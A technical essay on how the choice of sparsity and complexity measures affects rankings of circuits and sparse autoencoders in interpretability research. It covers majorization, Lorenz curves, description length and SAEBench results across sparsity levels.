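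A small change in the cap can also reverse the order of x and y. With a cap of 2, x has a penalty of 5 and y has 4, but with a cap of 4, x has 7 and y has 8. The order changes at a cap of 3.

### Which penalties respect the order

A penalty respects majorization if no list gets a lower penalty than one that majorizes it. Such penalties are called Schur-concave, and they need not be sums over entries. Tran and Webster (2017), in *A class of null space conditions for sparse recovery via nonconvex, non-separable minimizations*, note that every concave penalty respects the order as long as reordering the entries doesn't change its value. Their examples include powers with exponents between 0 and 1, capped L1, and L1 minus L2. The ratio L1/L2 is not concave, so that result doesn't cover it, but it also respects the order, because a transfer lowers the sum of squares without changing L1 and so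 raises the ratio.

*Measures and algorithms for best basis selection* (Kreutz-Delgado and Rao, 1998) proposes the Schur-concave functions as the admissible measures of sparsity. If a researcher accepts this class and the totals are equal, the running totals determine whether a ranking by complexity is robust.

Some measures in use fall outside this class. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, include a sum of negative powers over the non-zero entries. With an exponent of −½, that penalty is 0.82 for y and 1.02 for z, so z ranks behind y even though z majorizes y. A negative power penalises weak entries more than strong ones, and z has a weak entry, 2. Kurtosis, a measure of how peaked a distribution is, fails more subtly. Hurley and Rickard compare (0.3, 1, 2) with (0.31, 0.99, 2), which moves 0.01 from a larger entry to a smaller one. Kurtosis rises, although it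 should fall because the entries are now more even.

Including the error extends Pareto dominance from one complexity measure to a whole family. Suppose the lists for explanations A and B have equal totals. If A has no more error than B and its list majorizes B's, then A scores at least as well for every λ and every concave φ. If A has more error, B scores better when λ is close to zero. If A's list does not majorize B's, some cap gives A the higher penalty, and B scores better under that cap once λ is large enough.

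An SAE produces a new list for every token. If the penalty is a sum, the penalty over a text is the sum over all the entries of all the lists, so a researcher can pool each SAE's lists into one long list and compare the pooled lists. One SAE can have a robustly lower average penalty even if its list is less concentrated than the other's on some tokens.

Evaluators often check a ranking with a second metric instead. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of explaining which parts of a temperature map led a network to its prediction. It scores each method on five properties, including complexity, using two metrics for each. A second metric is a sensible precaution, but agreement between metrics does not establish majorization. In *Information cost functions*, Šikić and Wickerhauser (2001) found that even agreement across the whole family of norms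 does not establish it.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Let a = (10, 5, 5, 0) and b = (8, 8, 2, 2). List a is sparser by power sums with any exponent except 1, where the lists tie. It is also sparser by L0, entropy and the Gini index. But a's two largest entries add up to 15 and b's to 16, so a does not majorize b. With each entry capped at 5, the penalty is 15 for a and 14 for b, which makes b the sparser list.

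We can check all the powers at once by multiplying each list by 3 and again by 2, then combining the results into one list of eight entries. The longer version of a does majorize the longer version of b, so every power sum ranks it as at least as sparse. Each longer list's power sum is the original's times 3ᵖ + 2ᵖ, so the original lists have the same order.

### Lists with different totals

Two SAEs rarely produce lists with exactly the same total. When the totals differ, the theorem fails as stated, because φ(t) = t and φ(t) = −t are both concave but rank the lists in opposite orders. A sensible penalty does not fall as strength increases, so the natural fix is to allow only concave functions that never decrease.

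The running totals then have to start from the smallest entry. List u has a penalty no higher than v's for every increasing concave φ exactly when, for every k, the k smallest entries of u add up to no more than the k smallest entries of v. If the lists differ in length, the shorter list is padded with zeros. When k covers the whole list, the condition compares the two totals, so the simpler list can't have more total strength. The proof uses the same caps as before.

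The alternative is to normalise first, dividing each entry by its list's total and comparing the shares by ordinary majorization. This can reverse the ranking, even when each ranking holds across its own class of penalties. For example, if w = (2, 1, 0, 0) and z = (10, 2, 0, 0), the running totals from the smallest entry up are 0, 0, 1 and 3 for w, and 0, 0, 2 and 12 for z. So w is at least as simple under every increasing concave penalty on raw strengths. But w's nonzero shares are 67% and 33%, while z's are 83% and 17%, so z is at least as simple under every concave penalty on shares.

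Researchers therefore have to decide whether the penalty should depend on strength itself. The argument for normalising is that raw strength is partly a convention. Doubling the length of each latent's direction and halving its strength leaves an SAE's reconstruction unchanged but halves its L1. *Unknown sparsity in compressed sensing* (2015) also says that sparsity should depend on relative magnitudes. But researchers can remove the arbitrariness by fixing every direction at length one, so that a latent's strength is how far the latent moves the reconstruction.

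Normalising does not undo the shrinkage that L1 training causes, either. If the latents' directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, each active strength loses λ/2. With λ = 2, true strengths of 6 and 2 become 5 and 1. The larger strength's share of the total rises from 75% to 83%, so the shrunken list looks simpler both before and after normalising. A researcher who compares an L1-trained SAE with a TopK SAE should re-estimate the strengths first, because shrinkage error would otherwise account for some of the apparent simplicity.

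### Lorenz curves and Atkinson's theorem

Economists faced the same problem when comparing incomes. They plot the share of all income that the poorest 10%, 20% and so on of people receive, which gives a Lorenz curve. The curve is a straight diagonal if everyone has the same income, and otherwise falls below the diagonal. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) defines the Gini index as twice the area between the curve and the diagonal.

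A Lorenz curve can also describe a list of latents. The smallest two entries hold 8% of the total in x and nothing in y or z. The smallest three hold 25% in x, 50% in y and 17% in z. So z's curve is never above either of the others, and the curves for x and y cross. For lists of equal length, one list's shares majorize another's exactly when its Lorenz curve is never above the other's. Arnold (2007) remarks in *Majorization* that researchers in different fields reinvented the idea many times under different names, including the Lorenz ordering.

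In 1970 the economist Tony Atkinson asked when every reasonable measure of social welfare would prefer one distribution of income to another. These measures add up each person's utility, and Atkinson assumed only that utility is increasing and strictly concave, so an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. For a fixed total income, the Lorenz ranking is exactly the ranking on which all these measures agree, as Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) summarise in *Inequality and welfare in market economies*. Aaberge et al. (2017) note that Kolm had independently put forward similar ideas in 1969.

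This is the majorization theorem with the preference reversed. Economists want a high sum of utilities, which favours equal incomes, while interpretability researchers want a low sum of penalties, which favours concentrated strengths. Both use the same kind of transfer. Gajdos (2004) explains that if two populations have the same size and total income, and one has a higher Lorenz curve, a finite sequence of transfers from richer to poorer people turns the lower curve's distribution into the higher one's. When the totals differ, economists plot running totals of income instead of shares. *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, a training module from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives a step-by-step procedure for this check.

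The economist Hugh Dalton argued in 1920 that anyone measuring inequality should state the values behind the measure. *Comparing Income Distributions* credits Atkinson's paper with finally achieving this, 56 years after Gini's. Choosing between entropy and the Gini index for latents involves a similar judgement about how much a weak latent adds to the work of understanding compared with a strong one. Most papers that report a sparsity score could usefully include a sentence on that judgement.

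Lorenz curves for real incomes often cross, which leaves many pairs unranked, and there is little reason to expect fewer crossings with SAEs. Researchers can respond by defending a smaller class of penalties. For x and y, every power with an exponent strictly between 0 and 1 gives y the lower penalty. A researcher who can justify using only those powers has a robust ranking of the pair, even though capped penalties would reverse it.

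### Six criteria for a measure of sparsity

Hurley and Rickard tried to choose among measures by asking how a good one should behave. They took four criteria, which go back to Dalton, from the study of income inequality and two from earlier work on sparsity. Under each criterion, the measure should rise, fall or stay the same when a list changes in a certain way.

| Criterion | Change | Sparsity should | Example |
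|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move strength from a larger entry to a smaller one | fall | (0, 1, 3, 5) to (0, 2, 3, 4) |
| Scaling | Multiply every entry by the same number | stay the same | (0, 1, 3, 5) to (0, 2, 6, 10) |
| Rising Tide | Add the same amount to every entry | fall | (1, 3, 5) to (1.5, 3.5, 5.5) |
| Cloning | Repeat the whole list | stay the same | (1, 3) to (1, 1, 3, 3) |
| Bill Gates | Keep raising one entry that is already large enough | rise | (0, 1, 3, 5) to (0, 1, 3, 20) |
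| Babies | Add entries of zero | rise | (0, 1, 3, 5) to (0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5) |

Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures. Only the Gini index met all six criteria, so they encourage researchers to use it. The Hoyer measure, a rescaled version of L2/L1, failed only the Cloning criterion.

Some of the six criteria follow from the others. Hurley and Rickard prove that Robin Hood and Scaling together imply Bill Gates, and that these two plus Cloning imply Babies. Robin Hood and Scaling also imply Rising Tide, because adding a constant to every entry and then dividing by the new total moves every share towards equality, which a series of Robin Hood transfers could also do. A measure that satisfies Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning therefore satisfies all six, so the case for the Gini index depends on whether those three suit explanations.

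Because of this dependence, one of Hurley and Rickard's results must be wrong. They mark L2/L1 as passing Robin Hood and Scaling but failing Rising Tide, yet in their own example it falls from 0.66 to 0.64, as Rising Tide requires. Their entropy results also need care, because their formulas differ from the entropy of shares used here, which does pass Robin Hood.

Robin Hood is the safest of the three, since majorization is defined by Robin Hood transfers. But Hurley and Rickard require each transfer to strictly reduce sparsity. L0 and L1 fail only because a transfer sometimes leaves them unchanged, and neither ever contradicts majorization. It is also not obvious that a strict reduction is right for explanations. Someone who has to interpret every active latent has two to study in both y = (6, 6, 0, 0) and z. Concentrating activation in one latent helps that person only if the other is weak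 enough to ignore.

Scaling is natural for wealth, because counting in cents instead of dollars makes nobody richer, but it is debatable for features. Under Scaling, the list (0.09, 0.02, 0.01, 0) is exactly as sparse as x, although a researcher could delete all of it and barely change the reconstruction. An empty circuit has no score, and very weak lists can get extreme scores. In *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy*, Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues (2015) point out that their scale-invariant measures give two equal nonzero entries the lowest possible sparsity and one nonzero entry beside a zero the highest, however weak the entries are.

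The cloning criterion is harder to defend. A country and its exact twin, taken together, are as unequal as the country alone. But a circuit with twice as many edges and the same pattern of importance is roughly twice as much to read, and any penalty summed over edges doubles. Hurley and Rickard concede that the criterion is controversial, but argue that a measure should converge as one draws more samples from the same distribution. That is a good reason to average over tokens, so that the score does not grow with the number tested, but it does not justify ignoring the number of latents or edges.

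The same doubts apply to the two remaining criteria, Bill Gates and Babies. Under Bill Gates, one latent that fires very strongly on every token would make an SAE look sparse whatever the other latents did. Under Babies, adding latents that never fire makes an SAE count as sparser. In the example, x has a Gini index of 0.58 and y has 0.50. Adding two of these dead latents to y's dictionary raises its index to 0.67, above x's, without changing the explanation. Dead latents make no difference under an additive penalty with φ(0) = 0, and description length penalizes a larger dictionary. Hurley and Rickard's version of L0 satisfies Babies only because it counts zeros instead of non-zero entries.

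Sheng and colleagues report that the PQ Index, like the Gini index, meets all six. The PQ Index is one minus a ratio of two norms, adjusted for the length of the list. Whether the Gini index meets all six can depend on its normalisation. Pastor and colleagues use a slightly different normalisation and find that the Gini index fails Cloning, although the two versions always rank lists of equal length in the same order.

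Two measures can meet all six criteria and still disagree. Take the invented lists (7, 5, 0, 0) and (9, 1, 1, 1). The Gini index is 0.54 for the first and 0.50 for the second, which makes the first sparser. The PQ Index built from L1 and L2 is 0.30 for the first and 0.35 for the second, which makes the second sparser. The Lorenz curves of these lists cross, and the six criteria cannot settle which list is simpler. For such a pair, a ranking based only on the Gini index is an artefact of the chosen penalty, unless there is some further reason to prefer that index.

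### What majorization ignores

Majorization sorts the entries before comparing lists, so it ignores which latent each strength belongs to. It treats (10, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 10) as identical. This is reasonable if nobody knows anything about the latents, but researchers often know something. They may have a well-tested interpretation of one latent and no idea what another does.

A penalty that takes this into account need not respect majorization. Suppose y and z describe the same token with the same dictionary, and the penalty per unit of strength is 3 on the first latent, which nobody understands, and 1 on the second, which has a clear meaning. Then the total penalty is 32 for z and 24 for y, so y is now simpler, although z majorizes it. Tran and Webster leave such penalties out of their theory because a preference for some entries over others can lead away from the sparsest solution.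 That objection is fair if sparsity is the goal, but preferring interpretable latents seems quite reasonable if the goal is to understand the network.

A concentrated list also does not show that its latents correspond to anything. A list of strengths would not reveal the mixed latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, because it records how strongly each latent fires, not what makes it fire.

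## Changing what is counted: edges, nodes, features or bits

The strength and shape of a penalty matter only once a researcher has decided what to count. Suppose two hypothetical circuits, P and Q, reproduce a behaviour equally well. P has 150 edges among 20 nodes, and Q has 90 edges among 60 nodes. Q scores better at every positive λ if the penalty counts edges, but P does if it counts nodes. Each circuit therefore Pareto-dominates the other under one of the two measures of size.

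A researcher can also count both edges and nodes. Li and Janson's objective allows this because it adds a general sparsity term to the ablation loss instead of a fixed count of edges. If one node counts as much as c edges, P has a size of 150 + 20c and Q has a size of 90 + 60c. They are the same size at c = 1.5, and P is smaller when c is higher. Someone who has to work out what each component does might well set c at 10 or more, while someone who only wants to trace where information flows might set it at zero.

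### What a node costs in edges

Benchmarks need a common unit if they are to compare circuits made of nodes with circuits made of edges. Mueller and colleagues convert everything to edges. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including part of a node counts as the same fraction of them:

size = sum, over the circuit's edges (u, v), of the share of u's neurons that the circuit keeps

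A neuron here is any single entry of a component's output. They then divide by the number of edges in the whole network.

The size of a node therefore depends on its position. In the GPT-2 Small graph, a component can pass its output to every later one, and each attention head receives three separate edges from every earlier component because it uses its input in three ways. A head in the first of the twelve layers has 409 outgoing edges, while a head in the last has 2. One first-layer head is thus larger than all twelve last-layer heads together, which have 24 outgoing edges, although it would be a twelfth of their size if nodes were counted. When a component's 409 outgoing edges are divided among 768 neurons, each neuron counts as about half an edge, or about a quarter of a whole last-layer head.

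Mueller and colleagues found that methods for selecting nodes did poorly, and they suggest this is likely because each node counts as many edges. The numbers above support this explanation. One first-layer head takes up 1.3% of the graph, so no node-level circuit that contains it can qualify at the smallest sizes in their benchmark, which start at 0.1%. However, they did not repeat the comparison with size measured in nodes, so they have not shown how much of the deficit comes from counting edges.

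Another of their tests does not depend on size. They trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method's scores separated the true edges from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Two node-level methods scored 0.30 and 0.62, while the corresponding edge-level methods scored between 0.71 and 0.81. This is some evidence that the node methods are worse for other reasons too. But the test is still based on individual edges, and a method that scores whole nodes must give all of a node's outgoing edges the same score.

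There is good reason to convert node counts to edge counts when the aim is to describe what a circuit contains, because a node-level circuit keeps all of each node's connections. The reason is weaker when the aim is to understand each component, since "this head copies names" is one thing to learn whether the head has 2 outgoing edges or 409.

### Counting one circuit and testing another

A researcher who counts edges can still accidentally test a larger circuit than the one they counted. Makou and colleagues compared an edge-level test, which preserves only the selected edges, with a source-level test, which preserves every outgoing edge of the selected nodes, including unselected ones.

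Their measurements come from a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of words, some distractors, and the start of the same sequence, which it has to continue. They ran ACDC on five versions of the task, four using words from different frequency ranges and one using a mixture, and took the edges it selected in all five as the core. The core gave the right answer 12% to 62% of the time when tested at edge level, depending on the model, and 51% to 99% of the time at source level. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in a model with 70 million parameters to 85 in one with 1.4 billion.

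The inflation occurred because the core contained 48% to 91% of the circuits' nodes, and restoring every outgoing edge of those nodes brought back much of what the selection had left out. These figures apply only to the shared core. The inflation should usually be smaller for a complete circuit, which has less accuracy left to gain.

When a source-level accuracy is reported beside an edge count, the accuracy is measured on a larger subgraph than the one whose edges are counted. For example, one hypothetical circuit has a single edge from each of ten first-layer heads, and another has both edges from each of ten last-layer heads. The first looks half as large, with 10 edges against 20, but a source-level test preserves 4,090 edges for the first and only 20 for the second. If the first circuit is also more accurate, it appears better on both measures, even though its accuracy was measured with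 about 200 times as many edges.

The remedy is to measure error and size on the same subgraph. Researchers can pair an edge-level error with the number of selected edges, or a source-level error with the number of edges the test preserves. Mueller and colleagues use the second edge count when a circuit includes whole nodes.

### How finely to divide the network

Researchers also choose how finely to divide the network into nodes. They often call a circuit minimal if removing any single part changes its performance. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván describe a toy network in which a finer division makes this condition easier to satisfy, even though there are more small parts to remove.

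The network has a node A that performs the task perfectly, a node that always outputs −1 and a node that always outputs +1, and it outputs their sum. The two constants cancel, so A alone would do just as well. But removing only one constant leaves the sum off by 1 and ruins the answer, and so does removing A, so the full network is minimal. Merging the two constants into one node, O, which always outputs zero, leaves the computation the same. But O can be removed without changing the output, so the full network is no longer minimal.

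A finer division can also have the expected effect. Niels and Iván keep the two constants separate and add a node that sums them and passes the result on. Removing only this new node does not change the answer, so the full network again fails the test.

A penalised score handles this case better than the minimality test does. A alone has the same error as the full network and fewer nodes under each division, so it has the better score at every positive λ. But a search that removes one part at a time, as ACDC does, would not find A under the first division. It would keep all three nodes, because removing either constant alone would greatly increase the error. With the constants merged, the same search would remove O and reach A. A circuit can therefore look larger than a rival simply because the network was divided in a way that kept the search from removing two cancelling parts together.

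### Counting bits

For SAEs, the usual unit is the number of active latents, L0. The lookup table described earlier, which gives every activation its own latent, reconstructs perfectly with one active latent per token, so under L0 it beats any ordinary SAE at every λ. But it shows nothing about how activations are built from shared parts.

Ayonrinde and colleagues instead measure description length, the number of bits needed to send the network's activations to a friend. For each token, the sender states which latents fire and how strongly. The friend also needs the dictionary to rebuild the activations, so the full cost has three parts:

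description length = names of the active latents + their strengths + the dictionary

As the lookup table's dictionary grows without limit, the cost of each name does too, while L0 stays at 1.

But this growth is slow, because doubling the dictionary adds only one bit to each name. Ayonrinde and colleagues count many bits for the lookup table because they give it an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. A table that covers only the tokens in an actual dataset needs far fewer. For a million tokens, each name takes 20 bits and each strength takes 7, for a total of 27 bits per token. The public GPT-2 SAE discussed earlier needs 1,405 bits per token, so this count ranks the useless table far above it.

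The table loses the comparison once the dictionary is counted. The calculation below covers a million tokens and assumes 7 bits for every number, including those in the dictionary.

| Explanation | L0 | Bits per token without dictionary | Bits per token with dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| SAE | 65 | 1,405 | 1,539 |
| Lookup table | 1 | 27 | 5,403 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of their examples, on the grounds that its size is fixed while the number of bits needed for the activations grows with the dataset. This is true of the SAE, whose dictionary takes about 134 million bits, or 134 bits per token here, and would be negligible over a billion tokens. But the lookup table gains a new row with every new token, and each row takes as many bits as the activation itself. The table can therefore never beat sending the raw activations,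 however long the text. Counting bits shows that the table is useless only if its rows are included in the count.

The SAE also has more error than the table. For a fair comparison, Ayonrinde and colleagues first choose an error tolerance. They then train several SAEs that meet it, round the strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and pick the SAE with the shortest description. Fixing the error also removes λ, because only complexity is left to compare.

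They tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, using SAEs with nearly identical reconstruction errors and about 5 bits for each strength. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small, point-like fragments of digits, while very wide SAEs with few active latents learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description fell between the two, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Choosing by L0 would have favored the very wide SAEs instead.

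Strokes are an appealing answer, and the method found them without anyone rating the latents. But the evidence comes from one simple dataset, where people already know what a good decomposition looks like, and the researchers themselves judged strokes to be more interpretable. The result supports including description length in the admissible class, but not excluding every other measure.

### Where L0 and description length disagree

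L0 and description length can also rank two ordinary dictionaries differently. For example, two concepts might each occur on 10% of tokens. One dictionary has a latent for each concept. The other has one latent for the first concept alone, one for the second alone, and one for both together. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this case to study feature splitting, in which an SAE replaces one general latent with several narrower ones.

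Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. The three-latent version always has a lower L0, because it needs only one active latent when the concepts occur together. To count bits, Ayonrinde and colleagues treat each latent as a separate yes-or-no signal. A latent that fires with probability p costs −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per token. With invented frequencies, the results are:

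| Dictionary | L0, together on 1% of tokens | Bits, together on 1% | L0, together on 8% | Bits, together on 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two latents | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Three latents | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

If the concepts occur together on only 1% of tokens, as they would by chance, the two general latents score better in bits, while splitting scores better on L0. If they occur together on 8%, the combination is common enough to justify its own latent, and splitting scores better on both measures. The ranking in bits reverses at about 2.5%. Since the errors are equal, none of these rankings depends on λ.

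A hierarchy produces a more general disagreement. One dictionary could have two latents, "bird" and "animal that is not a bird". A second could have "animal" and "bird", and send the bird signal only when the animal latent is active. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those mention a bird. The first dictionary has an L0 of 0.5 and needs 1.62 bits per input. The second has a higher L0 of 0.75, because both latents fire for a bird, but needs only 1.5 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that L0 never rewards this kind of hierarchy, although people commonly organise concepts this way.

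These results depend on the code as well as the dictionary. In the splitting example, both dictionaries convey the same information, which is whether neither concept is present, only the first, only the second, or both. A sender who coded these four outcomes together would need the same number of bits with either dictionary, 0.94 in the first case and 0.68 in the second. The difference in the table comes only from coding each latent separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues do this because people need to be able to understand each latent without tracking all the others, which is a sensible view of interpretability but does not follow from information theory.

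### Does counting bits settle the matter?

Bits might still seem more fundamental than edges or latents, because anything can be written in them. The best-known attempt to make description length independent of the code is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it on some universal computer, meaning one that can run any program given a suitable interpreter. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of computer matters. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

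|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This holds because a program for V also runs on U with an interpreter for V in front of it. The shortest program for x on U is therefore longer than the shortest on V by at most the length of that interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, so c is the length of the longer interpreter, which does not depend on x.

But a fixed constant can be larger than the difference that matters. Suppose explanation A takes 1,000 bits on U and explanation B takes 1,400. A second computer, V, prints B and stops if the first bit of its program is 1. If the first bit is 0, V runs the rest of the program on U. On V, B takes 1 bit and A takes 1,001, so the ranking reverses. V is still universal, and no object's shortest program is more than one bit longer on V than on U. The theorem holds here with a constant of roughly 1,400 bits, because an interpreter for V that runs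 on U has to contain B.

The same trick works for any two distinct explanations. The theorem guarantees their order only if their lengths differ by more than 2c, since one description may grow by c while the other shrinks by c. The gap can exceed 2c if it grows with the amount of data. If c is 8 million bits, the size of a one-megabyte interpreter, and A saves 10 bits per token over B, the order is guaranteed after 1.6 million tokens. But a circuit does not get longer when it is tested on more text. Li and Janson's circuit of 385 edges has about 415 fewer edges than the comparable ACDC circuit. Naming one edge out of 32,491 takes about 15 bits, so the gap is roughly 6,200 bits if both circuits are plain lists of edges. With a 400-byte interpreter, 2c is 6,400 bits, so the theorem no longer guarantees their order.

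V is a contrived computer that nobody would use, but ordinary languages can also rank explanations differently. One invented circuit consists of all 432 edges from the heads in layer 1 to the heads in layer 2, and another consists of 30 scattered edges. In a language that can only list edges, at 15 bits each, the first takes 6,480 bits and the second takes 450. In a language with a phrase for "all edges between the heads of these two layers", the first takes perhaps 20 bits, while the second still takes about 450. Both languages are reasonable, so banning contrived computers narrows the set of admissible languages but still leaves more than one.

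Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed in general, so researchers still have to pick a particular code. They have to justify that choice just as they would justify counting edges rather than nodes.

### A description of what?

Description length also depends on which object the researcher describes. An SAE describes activations, which are the results of a computation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead describe the weights that carry out the computation. Their method splits a network's weight matrices into many simple pieces, called subcomponents, and is designed to use as few as possible on each input. They applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters.

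A lookup table is possible here too. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate set of weights for each training input, chosen only to give the right output on that input, plus one more set that makes the total equal the original weights. Each input then needs only one set, and the output is always correct, but the sets have nothing to do with how the network works.

Their remedy is to make the error term stricter rather than change the unit. They require the output to stay the same whichever combination of the supposedly unused pieces is removed. The lookup table fails this test because the weights invented for other inputs interfere when they are left in. This shows that changing the error term can sometimes be a better way to fix what looks like a bad complexity measure. However, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring robustness to every combination would exclude some good decompositions,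 and they have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness to require.

Penalties based on bits can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, depending on what the bits describe. Suppose a single piece does two unrelated jobs, each on 250 out of 1,000 tokens and never on the same token. Splitting it in two leaves L0, the number of active pieces per token, unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty that grows roughly as n log₂ n, where n is the number of tokens on which a piece is needed. Splitting lowers this penalty from about 4,483 to 3,983. With the same frequencies, however, splitting lengthens the code Ayonrinde and colleagues use to record which latents fire, from 1,000 bits to 1,623.

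Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Ayonrinde and colleagues count the bits needed to say which parts are active. Bushnaq and colleagues justify their penalty by the precision needed to specify each part, which is higher for frequently used parts because errors in them do more damage. They also say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error.

Bushnaq and colleagues go on to argue that neither description is quite the right one. Researchers want a short account of the whole computation, including how the pieces interact in the network's nonlinear steps, and a short list of weights is only a proxy for that. They say there is no principled general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, and call finding one an open problem. Counting bits also still requires setting penalty weights by hand. When they group the pieces into larger components by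 description length, a parameter controls the trade-off between the number of components and their complexity, and they did not tune it carefully.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, accept that part of the answer depends on the reader. They divide description length in two:

total = structural cost + interpretation cost

The structural cost covers the wiring between the parts and a specification of each part. The interpretation cost covers connecting those parts to concepts that a particular person understands. By their criterion, breaking a model into simpler parts improves the explanation exactly when the structural cost falls by at least as much as the interpretation cost rises.

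For example, suppose a new decomposition saves 3,000 bits of structure. A specialist who already knows the kinds of parts it uses might need 1,000 extra bits of explanation, while a newcomer might need 5,000. The new decomposition is then better for the specialist and worse for the newcomer. The reader's background acts much like the choice of computer in the invariance theorem, except that Gauderis and colleagues include it explicitly in the formula, so people can dispute it.

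The structural cost also depends on a choice of code, although they describe it as objective. They recommend a code that gives short descriptions to structures that people find easy to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks decompositions exactly as the interpretation cost does, lowering the structural cost always improves the explanation. This result is valid, but to verify the condition, a researcher would already have to know which decompositions are easier to interpret.

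Their total is also only an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation. If decomposition A totals 4,000 bits and B totals 5,000, the shortest explanation could still be 3,500 bits for A and 3,000 for B. A lower total is some evidence that an explanation is simpler, but it cannot establish a robust ranking, even for a single reader.

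## Rankings of sparse autoencoders across sparsity levels

Most published comparisons of SAEs rank designs rather than particular dictionaries, so the SAEs are refitted at each sparsity level. Finding out whether a ranking at one L0 holds at the next therefore requires training SAEs at both.

Karvonen and colleagues did this for SAEBench. They trained over 200 SAEs on the activations of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each design and dictionary size, they aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Their results cover L0 from 20 to 1,000, although earlier work had mostly stayed between 20 and 200. Every SAE saw the same text in the same order. The seven designs differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero:

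| Design | How it limits active latents |
|---|---|
| ReLU | An L1 penalty, as in the standard loss |
| P-anneal | A penalty on a power of each strength, with an exponent that starts at 1 and falls during training |
| Gated | One part of the encoder decides which latents are active, and another sets their strengths |
| JumpReLU | Each latent has a learned threshold and stays at zero below it |
| TopK | Only the K strongest latents on each token stay active |
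| BatchTopK | Only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens stay active, with an average of K per token |
| Matryoshka | BatchTopK, but the early latents must also reconstruct the activations on their own |

The last three let a researcher set L0 directly. With the other four, Karvonen and colleagues could only get close to a target L0 by adjusting the training penalty, so comparisons at "the same L0" are approximate.

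The loss for a Matryoshka SAE adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, for example the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and all of them. The first 1,000 have to reconstruct the input fairly well on their own, so they tend to represent general concepts, with more specific ones in later latents.

### What the eight metrics measure

SAEBench measures reconstruction by its effect on the language model. The evaluator replaces the model's activations with the SAE's version and checks how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token:

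loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with the SAE in place, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss. The formula has the same form as the one for circuit faithfulness.

Automated interpretability uses another language model as a judge. The judge reads passages on which a latent fires, writes a description of the latent, and uses it to predict which of 14 new passages make the latent fire. The score is the share of correct predictions. Ten of the 14 passages are random, so for a latent that rarely fires, a judge that always answered "none" would still score about 71%. Only about 29 points remain above that baseline, so small differences in score matter more than they seem to.

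Two metrics measure concept detection. In sparse probing, the evaluator finds the k latents most closely associated with a concept, such as a language or a profession, and trains a simple classifier on them. In the 1-sparse version, the classifier uses only one latent.

The other concept metric, absorption, measures a fault that a low L0 encourages. Suppose one latent stands for words starting with S and another for the word "snake". Both should fire on "snake", but the SAE can use one fewer active latent if the "snake" latent also encodes the first letter and the general one stays silent. The general latent might then work on 95% of S-words and fail on the rest for no apparent reason. L0 favoured "animal that is not a bird" over "animal" in the earlier example for the same reason. SAEBench reports one minus the amount of absorption, so higher is better.

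The remaining four metrics test disentanglement, or whether separate concepts have separate latents. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), the evaluator trains a classifier on only male professors and female nurses, so that it confuses profession with gender. The evaluator then zeroes some latents associated with gender, usually 20, and measures how much of the possible improvement in recognising professions this achieves. For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the evaluator trains one classifier per class and zeroes the latents most relevant to one class. The score is the damage to that class's classifier minus the average damage to the others.

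In RAVEL, the evaluator edits a fact by changing latents, for example so that the model says Paris is in Japan. The score depends on both whether the edit works and whether the model retains other facts, such as that Parisians speak French. In the unlearning test, the evaluator suppresses latents linked to dangerous biology and measures how far the model's accuracy on that subject falls while its accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%.

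### Which orders survive a change of L0

The results below are for Gemma-2-2B and the largest dictionaries unless stated otherwise. On loss recovered, the ranking is clear below an L0 of 100. From best to worst, it is BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the first five score about the same, while P-anneal and ReLU still score lower.

BatchTopK's lead also holds for every λ large enough that its rivals' best-scoring SAEs have an L0 below 100, by the same argument used for Li and Janson's circuits. At weaker penalties, there is little reason to prefer any of the five on reconstruction.

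| Order | Metric | L0 range |
|---|---|---|
| Every other design above ReLU | Loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL, TPP | No limit reported |
| P-anneal above Gated | Absorption | No limit reported |
| BatchTopK first, then TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka | Loss recovered | Below 100 |
| Matryoshka first | Absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR, TPP | 40 to 200, often not above |
| ReLU first | 1-sparse probing | Above 200 |

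Only the rankings in the first two rows might hold over the whole sweep. Karvonen and colleagues describe them as general trends and don't test them at each sparsity level, so there could be small exceptions. Still, ReLU's position near the bottom does not seem to result from the choice of L0.

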